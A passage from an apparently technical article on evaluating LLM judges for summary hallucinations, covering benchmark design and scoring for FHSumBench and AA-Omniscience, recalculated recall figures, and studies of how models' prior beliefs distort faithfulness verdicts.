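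Gemini's caution would be wasted in a true-or-false format. Suppose someone turned 100 of these questions into claims, half of them true. Assume that a model judges correctly when it knows the answer, rejects any claim that differs from what it recalls, and tosses a coin when it recalls nothing. A model with a wrong answer in memory will reject nearly all the claims, true and false, so it is right about half the time, the same as with a coin toss. The expected scores are

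Fable 5.1: 68 + 32/2 = 84

Gemini 4 Carbon: 59 + 41/2 ≈ 79

Fable 5.1 is now ahead, because only the number of known answers matters. The real scores could differ, since recognition might help one model more than the other. The questions are also deliberately difficult, and a judge would find it much easier to place Belfast in the United Kingdom than to answer them.

Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. By the time of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in 2026, it listed a top score of 33. The later rise from 33 to 54 probably understates the progress, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

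But newer models don't always decline to answer more often. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined less than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Anthropic also reported a "surprising number" of cases in which another of its models, Claude Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

### Finding the doubt behind a forced answer

Token probabilities can show how close a true-or-false decision was, just as they can for a rating. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) prompts the model to judge a proposed answer by replying only True or False, then uses a program to read the probabilities of the two words. A user could do the same with the factuality field and treat any probability close to 0.5 as "cannot tell". This works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 70% of the claims given a probability of 0.7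 are true.

An alternative is to ask the same question several times and treat changing answers as a sign that the model is guessing. This often misses errors, because a model can give the same wrong answer each time. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) usually sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. Among the questions that a model got wrong, all the sampled answers fell into one group in 39% of cases on one dataset and 99% on another, with the remaining datasets in between.

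The 99% comes from finance paragraphs in which company names and other names were easy to confuse. The researchers grouped answers by overall similarity, so two paragraphs that differed only in a name may have counted as having the same meaning. A finer measure of similarity worked much better on that dataset with GPT-5.4, which supports this explanation.

Token probabilities revealed some of the errors that repetition missed. On 200 finance and law questions from AA-Omniscience, wrong answers from GPT-5.4 looked more uncertain than right ones 51% of the time when uncertainty was measured by disagreement among the ten answers, and 72% of the time when the measure used token probabilities. Chance is 50%. Even so, when a model gave the same wrong answer every time, its token uncertainty was lower than that of a typical correct answer in 21% to 56% of cases, depending on the dataset. These models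 were answering questions rather than judging claims, but a model that had learned something false would presumably misjudge claims about it just as consistently.

Changing the form of a question may reveal more than repeating it. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compares a model's direct answer with the answer it reaches by breaking the question into steps, and treats disagreement as a reason to abstain. The steps improved accuracy less with frontier models than with weaker models, but disagreement was a more useful warning with frontier models. The method needs no retrieval, so a vanilla judge could use it, though it would need extra runs.

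The simplest change would be to let the judge answer "cannot tell", but whoever trains or scores it must then decide how much credit to give that answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with 1 point for a correct answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. Confident errors became rarer during training, while accuracy on questions the model could answer stayed about the same.

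That scheme suits open questions, where a guess might have a 5% chance of being right, but it wouldn't work for a true-or-false question. One of the two answers always has a probability of at least 50%, so guessing the likelier one scores, on average, at least as many points as abstaining. AA-Omniscience's scoring has the same problem, because a wrong answer loses only as many points as a right one gains.

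A wrong answer has to cost more. If a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, the judge should answer only when

p − c(1 − p) > 0, or p > c/(1 + c)

where p is now the probability of the likelier answer. With c = 1 the threshold is 50%, and with c = 9 it is 90%. An editor who considers one false verdict as bad as nine correct ones are good would choose c = 9. Faced with the 100 indistinguishable claims, of which 70 are true, the judge should then answer "cannot tell" every time.

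## The test that asks both questions at once

AA-Omniscience measures what a model can recall, and LLM-AggreFact measures how well it compares a claim with a document. FHSumBench, which Qi and colleagues built, tests both abilities on the same summary. A judge gets credit only if it assesses both faithfulness and factuality correctly.

Two older datasets recorded whether the unsupported material in summaries was true, but neither suited this purpose. One was XEnt, Cao and colleagues' collection of labelled names, places, dates and numbers. Its test set has only 240 summaries, and 29% of the labelled items in them are hallucinations of either kind.

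The other was M-XSum, which consists of the BBC summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated. After Qi and colleagues removed the summaries with inconsistent annotations, 912 remained, and 92% of these were non-factual hallucinations. This fits the original study's finding that most additions were wrong. The researchers kept M-XSum for comparison and made a more balanced set themselves.

### How the test summaries are made

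FHSumBench starts from summaries that are supposed to be correct and adds one piece of information to some of them:

1. Collect correct summaries of news articles. Some come from FactCollect, a compilation of earlier datasets, in which people had labelled them correct. Others come from XEnt, after deletion of the words that annotators had marked as non-factual hallucinations.
2. Use a program to find an entity in the summary, such as a person, place or organisation.
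3. To make a factual hallucination, append the entity's own short description from Wikidata.
4. To make a non-factual hallucination, append an unrelated description chosen at random.

The two Belfast summaries are examples of steps 3 and 4. The remaining summaries get no addition and make up the clean class.

| | Factual hallucination | Non-factual hallucination | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 501 | 410 | 425 |
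| Average words in the article | 433 | 448 | 471 |
| Average words in the summary | 29 | 27 | 20 |
| Average words added | 6 | 4 | 0 |

Nobody has to read and label the 1,336 summaries, because each label follows from how the summary was made. The labels are therefore only as reliable as the starting summaries and the assumption that the article doesn't already contain the added description.

Length is also an unintended clue, because even without the added words, the altered summaries would average about 23 words, compared with 20 for the clean ones. A detector trained on this data could learn to treat longer summaries as more suspicious. The length difference shouldn't help a vanilla judge, which sees one summary at a time and has no labelled examples.

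### Results for each class

Qi and colleagues report the share of each class that a judge labelled correctly. The table shows three of their vanilla judges: GPT-4o and two smaller open models, Qwen2.5-14B from Alibaba and Llama3-8B from Meta. The totals in the last column are calculated from the published percentages and the class sizes.

| Judge | Factual hallucinations | Non-factual hallucinations | Clean summaries | All 1,336 summaries |
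|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.5% | 94.9% | 50.6% | 807 (60.4%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 40.9% | 79.0% | 66.1% | 810 (60.6%) |
| Llama3-8B | 12.0% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 511 (38.2%) |

GPT-4o mislabelled only 21 of the 410 non-factual hallucinations, but 298 of the 501 factual ones and 210 of the 425 clean summaries.

A judge can miss a true addition or wrongly call it false. Qi and colleagues plotted GPT-4o's answers for each class and found that most methods were more likely to label unfaithful text non-factual than factual. Of the 911 summaries with an addition, the vanilla GPT-4o judge labelled at least 389 non-factual and at most 224 factual, although more than half of the additions were true. In the Scotland example, it returned false for both fields.

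The 94.9% is therefore less impressive than it looks. A judge that answers "unfaithful and false" whenever something seems wrong will label nearly all the non-factual hallucinations correctly, but it will mislabel many summaries in the other two classes. Qwen2.5-3B, an extreme case, correctly labelled every non-factual hallucination but only 4.2% of the factual ones and 1.2% of the clean summaries.

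Llama3-8B has the best score in the table on clean summaries, probably because it flagged so few summaries. Its overall result is poor. It was right on 511 summaries, only 10 more than a judge would get by always answering "factual hallucination".

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same total but make different mistakes. GPT-4o correctly labelled 65 more non-factual hallucinations, and Qwen2.5-14B correctly labelled 66 more clean summaries. Which is more useful depends on how common hallucinations are. Suppose a newsroom has 1,000 summaries, of which 900 are clean, 60 contain a true addition and 40 contain a false one. At the rates in the table, GPT-4o would correctly label 38 of the 40 false additions but mislabel about 445 of the clean summaries. Qwen2.5-14B would correctly label about 32 of the 40 and mislabel about 305 clean summaries.

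### Why the headline score is too low

The paper's main results table doesn't show these class accuracies. It gives an overall recall of 46.5% for GPT-4o and 31.8% for random guessing. These two figures seem to be averages over different numbers of classes, so the moderate gap between them may be misleading.

The accuracy for a class is the same as the recall for that class, so the macro average should be

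(40.5 + 94.9 + 50.6) / 3 = 62.0%

The published figure is the same sum divided by four, probably because common scoring software averages over every class that appears in either the correct labels or the judge's answers. "Faithful but false" is never correct in FHSumBench, so if GPT-4o gave that answer even once, the software would add a fourth class with a recall of zero. The mistake already lowers the accuracy for the summary's real class, so dividing by four penalizes it twice.

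The random baseline matches a division by three. Its class accuracies are 31.7%, 33.7% and 30.1%, which average 31.8%. The same is true of EntFA, an older detector that Cao and colleagues built to separate true additions from false ones. Dividing every total by three makes the scores comparable:

| Method | Published recall | Recall over three classes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.5% | 62.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.5% | 62.0% |
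| Llama3-8B | 29.8% | 39.7% |
| EntFA | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| Random guessing | 31.8% | 31.8% |

In the published figures, Llama3-8B is worse than random guessing. In the recalculated ones, it is clearly better than both random guessing and EntFA.

The random baseline also has an easier task than the vanilla judge, because it seems to choose among only the three possible labels. A judge that tossed a coin for each of its two fields would label about 25% of each class correctly. Even GPT-4o's 40.5% on factual hallucinations is well above that.

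The overall F1 probably has the same problem. Qi and colleagues report 46.1% for GPT-4o, which is the harmonic mean of the overall precision and recall. If the precision is also an average over four classes, the corrected F1 is about 61.5%.

This doesn't change the results for the separate classes, and the weakness on true additions remains. But anyone who quotes 46.5% as the share of summaries GPT-4o judged correctly is off by about 14 points.

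### Errors that summarization systems made themselves

Because the researchers inserted the hallucinations in FHSumBench, the judges' difficulty with true additions could be a product of the method. M-XSum offers a check, since its hallucinations come from real summarization systems. Most of the published percentages fit a set of 70 factual and 842 non-factual hallucinations, which implies these results:

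| Judge | Factual hallucinations | Non-factual hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 of 70 (50.0%) | 707 of 842 (84.0%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 of 70 (54.3%) | 613 of 842 (72.8%) |

Both models again do worse on factual hallucinations, but the gap is smaller on M-XSum than on FHSumBench. M-XSum has only 70 factual hallucinations, so the 95% interval for GPT-4o's 50.0% is roughly 39% to 61%. The dataset also has no clean summaries, and excluding summaries with inconsistent annotations probably removed many of the hardest cases.

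The overall scores need another correction here. GPT-4o's published recall on M-XSum is 44.7%, which is the sum of its two class accuracies divided by three. Dividing by two, the number of classes, gives 67.0%.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B to list everything in a summary that the source text did not support. Given only instructions, GPT-4o found 35% of the errors, and 70% of the errors it listed were real.

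The team then took 150 missed errors from each model and sorted them into four groups. For every model, the largest group was true information that the source lacked. In one example, the source describes a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid, and the summary correctly names the asteroid as Ryugu.

True additions could be the most common kind of missed error simply because they are the most common error, not because they are harder to detect. So the researchers had people replace the true additions with similar but false ones, such as another British city in place of London. The models caught 88.1% of the false versions.

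Since the researchers started from errors that a model had missed, a second run on the same text might have caught some of them, but probably not enough to explain a rise to 88.1%. The models were apparently much better at detecting that a statement was missing from the source when it was also false.

### Are the false additions too easy?

A random description will often be absurd. "Belfast, a city in America" at least correctly calls Belfast a city, but a random draw could just as well produce "Belfast, a genus of beetles", which a judge can reject without reading the article and with hardly any knowledge of Belfast. Real summarization systems tend to make more plausible mistakes, such as naming the wrong asteroid or minister.

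The results from Peisakhovsky and colleagues suggest that this inflates the scores only moderately. They deliberately made their false versions similar to the truth, and the models still caught 88.1% of them, compared with GPT-4o's 94.9% on FHSumBench. But their models only had to notice that the source did not support a statement, whereas a vanilla judge must also recognise that the statement is false.

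The facts are also easier than those in many news stories. The true descriptions come from Wikidata, so they are only available for entities with an entry there, and most of the names in these summaries didn't match one. FHSumBench therefore tests whether a judge knows facts such as Scotland being part of the United Kingdom, but it is a poor test of whether the judge can assess a claim about Joan Pryce, the councillor in the library example. This makes GPT-4o's low score on factual hallucinations more striking, because it probably knew most of the facts.

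### Doubtful labels

GPT-4o's 50.6% on clean summaries is surprisingly low. In Jacovi and colleagues' tests, the same model flagged only 12% to 17% of the accurate responses. Part of the difference could come from the format, since a vanilla judge has to get two fields right for every clean summary. Another part may come from summaries that aren't really clean.

XEnt is one possible source of such summaries. Qi and colleagues deleted the false additions from them but don't mention deleting the true ones. Cao and colleagues had found 441 true additions in their 800 summaries. If a summary still calls Mr Juncker the European Commission President when the article doesn't, the right verdict is "factual hallucination", but FHSumBench would count it as wrong.

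Summaries that people have labelled correct can also contain errors. Peisakhovsky and colleagues rechecked 500 summaries labelled consistent in an earlier dataset, using a language model to suggest possible errors for people to check. They found errors in 128 (25.6%). Their counts imply that they dropped another 88 because they couldn't decide. If FHSumBench's clean class had the same error rate, about 109 of its 425 summaries would contain a real error, which could account for up to half of GPT-4o's 210 mistakes on that class. The rate may well be different in FactCollect and XEnt, so this is only an indication of how much the labels could matter.

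The same errors would affect the altered summaries, because those summaries come from the same sources. If a summary with a hidden false statement received a true description, its label would be "factual hallucination" when the correct label is "non-factual".

Some of the mistakes on clean summaries are surely GPT-4o's own. Peisakhovsky and colleagues examined 100 false alarms from each of their four models, and two causes stood out. The models failed to make a simple deduction from the text, or they flagged omissions even though the instructions were to check only what the summary contained.

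The labels for factual hallucinations have a different problem. They depend on whether the description belongs to the entity, and no construction step checks the description against the article. Suppose an article refers to "the England striker Harry Kane" and the test summary adds "English footballer" after Kane's name. The article supports the addition, so a judge that finds no hallucination is right, but its answer counts as an error. Short Wikidata descriptions often state the most basic fact about a person or place, which a news article is also likely to mention.

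### True additions that a reader might accept

Many readers wouldn't object to "home nation of the United Kingdom" after the word Scotland, even when the article doesn't contain that description. FHSumBench allows only one answer, so a judge that applies a looser standard of faithfulness loses credit on hundreds of summaries.

The vanilla prompt may encourage that tolerance, because a true remark about Scotland arguably neither "deviates from" nor "misrepresents" the document. The prompt's definition of faithfulness is stricter, but it doesn't address true additions directly.

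Liu and colleagues later avoided this ambiguity when they tested GPT-6 Sol and Decider on RAGTruth, by telling the judge to assess faithfulness even if the added information "might be true in the real world". Adding this instruction to the FHSumBench prompt would be an easy experiment. If GPT-4o's accuracy on factual hallucinations rose sharply, much of the 40.5% would reflect an unclear instruction. If it barely changed, the problem would lie in how the model uses its knowledge.

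### One kind of hallucination

Nearly all the hallucinations in FHSumBench have the same grammatical form, a description placed directly after a name. Qi and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data could learn to recognise the form. It could then flag "Belfast, a city of the United Kingdom" because of the comma and the phrase after it, without comparing the summary with the article. A high score from a model fine-tuned on this kind of data would therefore be weak evidence that it can detect hallucinations.

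The benchmark also leaves out invented events and errors in how a summary connects its statements. It has no example like the summary of the library article that adds "to save money", because a motive isn't a description of an entity. Such a claim is often harder to check, since the judge can't recall a motive from memory as it can a city's location. FHSumBench scores may therefore overstate how well the judge does on summaries with this kind of error.

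Chen and colleagues listed the properties that a benchmark for detecting hallucinations should have and found that no existing benchmark had them all. One of the two largest gaps was a lack of tests with long documents. FHSumBench doesn't fill that gap, because its articles average 449 words.

Qi and colleagues published their work in July 2025, and nobody appears to have reported results for newer models on FHSumBench since, so the figures may well be out of date. In the tests by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4 flagged far more correct answers when asked about faithfulness than when asked about truth. A model that distinguishes the two that sharply would probably label more than 40.5% of the factual hallucinations correctly, but it might also wrongly flag even more of the clean summaries.

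## When the model's knowledge overrides the text

Because a vanilla judge uses one model for both verdicts, what the model knows can affect its verdict on faithfulness. Two different mistakes can result:

1. The judge passes a claim that the document doesn't support, because the model believes it. Suppose an article about Google gives no founding year and the summary adds that the company dates from 1998. The model knows this is true, and the judge calls the summary faithful.
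2. The judge rejects a claim that the document does support, because the model disbelieves it. The article says 2001, the summary repeats 2001, and the judge calls the summary unfaithful.

The second mistake involves a *knowledge conflict*, in which the text contradicts the model's intrinsic knowledge. The first can happen without a conflict, since the article may not mention the subject.

A model that passes true additions because they match what it learned in training would also pass a wrong founding year if it had learned one. It may also reject claims that the source supports, mostly when the news is surprising or recent. For example, if a town elected a new mayor after the model's training ended, a faithful summary of the election would contradict what the model learned.

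If a model wrongly accepts "founded in 1998" in a summary, it may have relied on what it learned in training or overlooked the phrase, and one verdict isn't enough to tell which. Researchers separate these causes by keeping the reading task the same and varying whether the claim matches the model's prior knowledge.

### Passing a claim because the model believes it

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) provided the early evidence in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. They gave the model pairs of short sentences from the Levy/Holt dataset and asked whether the first sentence, the premise, entails the second. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas".

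The researchers then replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one, so that the example began "George Bush resided in Texas". The conclusion is as true as before, but it no longer follows. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, and calculated

ratio = P("entails" | the model holds the conclusion true) / P("entails" | it does not)

A language model is more likely to accept a conclusion that its training text attests, a tendency called *attestation bias*. A model that judged only from the premise should accept attested and unattested conclusions at about the same rate, giving a ratio of about 1. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA-65B, 2.2 for GPT-3.5 and 2.0 for PaLM-540B.

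In a manual check of the new pairs, 86.6% were sound, 9.6% had a random premise that happened to entail the conclusion, and the rest were undecided. These accidental entailments could have raised the ratios somewhat if they were more common among the conclusions that the models rated as true.

LLaMA and PaLM had been trained only to predict text, so the bias doesn't depend on later training to follow instructions. Telling the models to ignore information from their training made little difference.

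A second experiment kept the verbs and changed the names. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the entailment still holds if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. GPT-3.5 recognised 92.3% of the entailments with the original names, 66.5% with rare names and 55.3% with common ones. The model rejected many supported claims because they were unfamiliar, which is a milder form of the second mistake. The drop was larger for common names, so a well-known person in a new situation may be harder to judge than an unknown one.

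*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) split the original Levy/Holt pairs by whether the right answer agreed with the model's belief about the conclusion. It scored the models on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than always answering "yes". Without worked examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B scored 82 and 81 when the right answer agreed with their belief, and about 0 when it didn't. A judge that never read the premise would score similarly, with 100 on the first group and 0 on the second.

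These results are extreme partly because the dataset is hard. It contains only entailments that hold in one direction, such as from "defeat" to "play". On RTE-1, a more ordinary set of inference questions, McKenna and colleagues found a much smaller gap for PaLM, which scored 87.1 when its belief agreed with the right answer and 83.4 when it didn't. GPT-3.5 still fell from 84.6 to 47.5.

### What newer models show

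Later evidence comes mainly from syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) built 1,280 of them, used 70% to study the models' internals and tested accuracy on the rest. In one syllogism, the premises that all canines are cats and all canines are dogs lead validly to the false conclusion that some dogs are cats. Another has the true conclusion that some dogs are canines, which doesn't follow from its premises that no dogs are cats and no canines are cats.

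The table shows the percentage of arguments that two models judged correctly, with and without written reasoning:

| Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but doesn't follow | 67.5 | 86.6 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
| False but follows | 60.9 | 93.1 | 60.9 | 92.5 |
| True and follows | 100.0 | 98.7 | 97.3 | 95.3 |
| False and doesn't follow | 98.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 99.9 |

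The first row tests whether a model accepts an unsupported conclusion because it is true, and the second tests whether it rejects a supported one because it is false. When answering directly, Qwen3-14B was wrong on about 9% of the arguments in the first row and 39% in the second, so the newer model had improved only on the first mistake. The percentages imply that the second row contains 87 arguments, which gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 71% for the model's 60.9% accuracy on them.

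The usual summary of such results is the *content effect*, the average advantage that a model has when belief and logic agree. For Qwen2.5-32B without reasoning, it is

½ × [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] ≈ 34.8 points

For Qwen3-14B, the figure is about 21 points without reasoning and less than 2 with reasoning. The vanilla prompt forbids written reasoning, so the results without reasoning are the ones that apply to a vanilla judge.

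The researchers also looked for the cause inside the models. They recorded the activations just before each verdict and subtracted the average for arguments the model called invalid from the average for those it called valid. The result is a vector (a list of numbers) that points from "invalid" towards "valid". They made a second vector the same way from statements the model called true or false.

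In the two models in the table, the vectors for validity and truth had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relationship). Comparisons with vectors for two other concepts gave values between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the truth vector to a model's activations could also change its verdict from "invalid" to "valid". Validity and truth therefore share part of their internal representation, at least in these models and for this kind of argument. This overlap could make it hard for a judge to give different answers on faithfulness and factuality, but the study didn't test summaries.

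Results on syllogisms probably overstate the problem for everyday summaries. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found that belief had little effect on simple inferences, where models were very accurate, and a substantial effect on harder syllogisms. Checking whether "voted to shut" supports "approved the closure" is closer to the simple inferences.

The problem was still the subject of a research competition in 2026. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), one of the entries, describes a test of 960 syllogisms balanced by validity and believability. Another entry, *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), gives the scoring rule, which divides a system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + content effect), so an accurate system loses points if its errors depend on believability.

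### Rejecting a claim that the text supports

In a larger study, *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer. Each model had to judge whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. In some cases, the researchers had replaced the reference with a wrong answer.

One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The right answer is Shere Khan, and the replacement was Bing Russell. This gives four pairings:

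| Reference answer | Candidate answer | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

The candidates were full sentences, but the comparison is trivial for anyone who follows the instructions. Many judges still failed when the reference was false. The table below shows the percentage of correct verdicts on SciQ, a set of science questions, with replacements drawn at random from other answers of the same type. The last two columns split the false-reference cases by candidate.

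| Judge | True reference | False reference | False candidate that matches it | True candidate that contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 91.8 |

With a false reference, GPT-4o rejected about 86% of the candidates that matched the reference and about 86% of those that contradicted it (last two columns). It mostly behaved as if a candidate had to agree with both the reference and the facts, so its 49.8% score was not the result of guessing. A judge that graded purely from its own beliefs would have accepted the true candidates and scored 0%.

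The reasoning version of Qwen-3-4B had a similar overall score for the opposite reason. It accepted nearly all the candidates that matched the false reference, but also 76% of the true ones that contradicted it, as if matching either the reference or its own knowledge were enough. If an article gave 2001 as the date of something that happened in 1998, this judge would accept a summary that said 1998, whereas GPT-4o would reject one that said 2001. Most of GPT-5's few errors also came from accepting true candidates that contradicted the reference.

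### Is belief really the cause?

A false reference might cause a judge to make errors for reasons unrelated to the model's own knowledge. To test this, Lee and colleagues found questions on which a judge's own answer differed from the dataset's, and used the judge's answer as the replacement reference. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the dataset's answer was "separationism".

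With these replacements, accuracy was almost the same under both references on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google. GPT-4o's accuracy there had fallen by 37.3 points with random replacements and by 13.0 with plausible but wrong ones. The judges could evidently follow a changed reference as long as it matched their own knowledge.

This result is puzzling because, on these questions, the original reference was the one that differed from the judge's answer. If strong beliefs always overrode the reference, judges should have done worse with the original one, and the gap should have reversed instead of disappearing. The beliefs were probably weak, since the judges tended to get these questions wrong, and an answer like "separationism" looks acceptable once a judge sees it.

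Other comparisons also suggest that judges err because of what they already believe. Judges lost more accuracy when the replacement was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. They lost less on questions about fast-changing facts, where a model is less likely to have a firm belief. If the same holds for summaries, a judge would follow an article about last week's council vote more readily than one that gives the wrong boiling point of water.

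The random replacements are also much stranger than most errors in real documents. One names Bing Russell as Mowgli's enemy, for example, and a judge might reasonably treat such replacements as mistakes in the task. But even with plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell from 99.1% to 77.1%, while GPT-5's fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

Telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its loss on random SciQ replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but chain of thought increased the loss to 66.2 points. With chain of thought, its accuracy with a false reference was therefore below 34%. A judge that rejected everything would get 50%, so GPT-4o must also have accepted at least 32% of the true candidates that it should have rejected.

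The researchers read 50 of the explanations in which chain of thought had turned a right verdict into a wrong one. All 50 drew on the model's own knowledge. For the question about Mowgli's enemy, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect, gave Shere Khan as the right answer and rejected a candidate that matched the reference exactly. However, chain of thought reduced the loss on all four datasets when the replacements were plausible.

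### Why GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5

GPT-5's losses were small, but *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) reports a much worse result for the later GPT-5.2. When the model had to answer questions using only a passage, its accuracy was about 31 points lower for passages that implausibly contradicted its beliefs than for passages that agreed with them.

The researchers first asked each model about possible answers in several ways and kept the questions on which its answers were consistent. They then paired each question with a passage that agreed with the model's answer, one that plausibly contradicted it, and one that a language model had rewritten to be implausible. In one implausible passage, the US Navy uses the Whitehead torpedo in 1752, more than a century before it actually did.

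The effect depended on the task. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-14B on the first two tasks and GPT-5.2 on the third. The copying scores measure word overlap, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Passage agrees | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the sentence that answers the question | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage only | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
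| Ignore the passage and answer from memory | 89.2 | 33.7 | 71.8 |

The contradiction did not affect copying, but it made answering from the passage much harder. This difference helps to reconcile the two studies. A judge in the reference test could compare a short answer with a sentence that repeated it, which is close to copying. GPT-5.2 had to work out the answer from a passage and choose from four options, one of which was the answer it would have given without the passage.

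The quality of the passages may explain some of the 31 points. The instructions for the implausible versions required removing any explanation and allowed violations of logic, so some passages may have been poor evidence for any answer, although two language models had checked that they led to the intended one. When the plausible contradictions came with an explanation, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy when answering from the passage alone rose from 70.2% to 85.5%. News articles usually provide context for their main claims, so a judge may accept a surprising headline more easily than an unexplained detail later in the article.

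Checking a summary falls between the two tasks. A judge only has to match a sentence copied from the article, but it has to interpret more when the sentence is a paraphrase or a conclusion drawn from several paragraphs. A judge as good as GPT-5 might therefore have little trouble checking "founded in 2001" when the article uses the same words, but more trouble with "founded in the new century".

The vanilla judge must also decide whether a summary is true, and the last row of the table suggests that the document can distort that verdict, just as prior belief can distort the verdict on faithfulness. GPT-5.2 was told to ignore the passage, yet a plausible contradiction reduced its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. "Accuracy" here means sticking to the answer the model had given earlier. Many of the questions have more than one defensible answer, so switching wasn't always unreasonable, but it did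 violate the instruction. A judge that behaved this way would tend to call a faithful summary true even when the article contained an error that the model could have recognised.

Sun and colleagues also used GPT-4o to grade free-text answers and compared its grades with those of two people on 50 examples. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.90 between the two people and averaged 0.79 between GPT-4o and each person.

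One disagreement involved the question of whether a toothache can be treated at home. The passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, and the expected answer was "yes". GPT-4o had been instructed not to fact-check, but it rejected a reply that repeated the passage, giving the danger of the advice as its reason. Factual knowledge may not be the only cause, since safety training could also make a model less likely to mark such a reply as correct.

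### The evidence from summaries

These experiments all use isolated sentences, syllogisms or questions. Lee and colleagues say their findings do not directly show that the same failure occurs in summarization. A full article gives a judge more evidence than a one-word reference but takes more work to read.

The most direct evidence on summaries is a small analysis by Qi and colleagues of 30 errors that GPT-4o made on FHSumBench with chain of thought. Their descriptions imply that all 30 errors involved true information added to the summary, which should be labeled "factual hallucination".

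| What GPT-4o did | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the summary as free of hallucination | 19 | 63.3% |
| Called the added fact false | 9 | 30.0% |
| Made a slip in its reasoning or its final answer | 2 | 6.7% |

The 19 cases resemble the first mistake, but they may not all come from the model's memory. Qi and colleagues say the model either relied on its intrinsic knowledge or assumed the added information was faithful, and they don't count the two separately. A model could treat an addition as faithful without having learned whether it is true.

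GPT-4o described the phrase in the summary that calls Scotland the "home nation of the United Kingdom" as "factual but irrelevant to the core details of the study", and labeled the summary faithful. It may have passed the summary because it treated the phrase as unimportant, rather than because the phrase is true.

The false additions in FHSumBench help to separate these explanations. If GPT-4o simply assumed that additions were faithful, it should have passed false ones too. With chain of thought, it mislabelled 78% of the true additions. If the 30 errors are typical, it passed about half of all the true additions as clean (0.78 × 0.63 ≈ 0.49). It labelled 94% of the false additions correctly, so it passed at most 6% of them. Whether an addition was true therefore seems to have had a large effect on whether GPT-4o reported a hallucination.

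This estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for 19 out of 30 runs from about 46% to 78%, and many of FHSumBench's random false descriptions are easy to spot. But it fits the results of Peisakhovsky and colleagues, who used more plausible false additions and found that models detect unsupported claims much more often when the claims are also false. Both results suggest that judge models overlook unsupported claims because the claims match the models' own knowledge.

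Qi and colleagues attribute the nine cases in the second row of the table to a different problem, insufficient evidence. In these cases, GPT-4o called a true statement false because the article contained no evidence for it, relying on the text over its own knowledge.

None of the 30 errors shows a judge rejecting a claim that the article supports. FHSumBench couldn't test this properly, because it contains no altered articles.

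### Changing the article

Testing for the second mistake in summaries requires articles that contradict the judge's knowledge. No published study appears to have altered articles to create such contradictions and recorded the judge's verdicts on faithfulness.

The closest method is *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which changes one fact in a source and keeps the summary the same. For example, "nearly three quarters of primary schools" becomes "nearly two thirds". The method then compares the probability a language model assigns to the summary given each version of the source. If the summary mentions the fact, its probability should change more than if the summary leaves it out. The method is meant to detect omissions, so it doesn't ask a judge for a verdict or check the model's own knowledge.

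Its editing rules would still be useful. The new fact must change the meaning and not just the wording, be of the same type as the one it replaces, fit the sentence grammatically, and be plausible in context.

A decisive test could start by asking a judge several times, without any article, when Google was founded. If it consistently answers 1998, the researchers would prepare three versions of an article and two versions of a summary. The right verdicts on faithfulness are:

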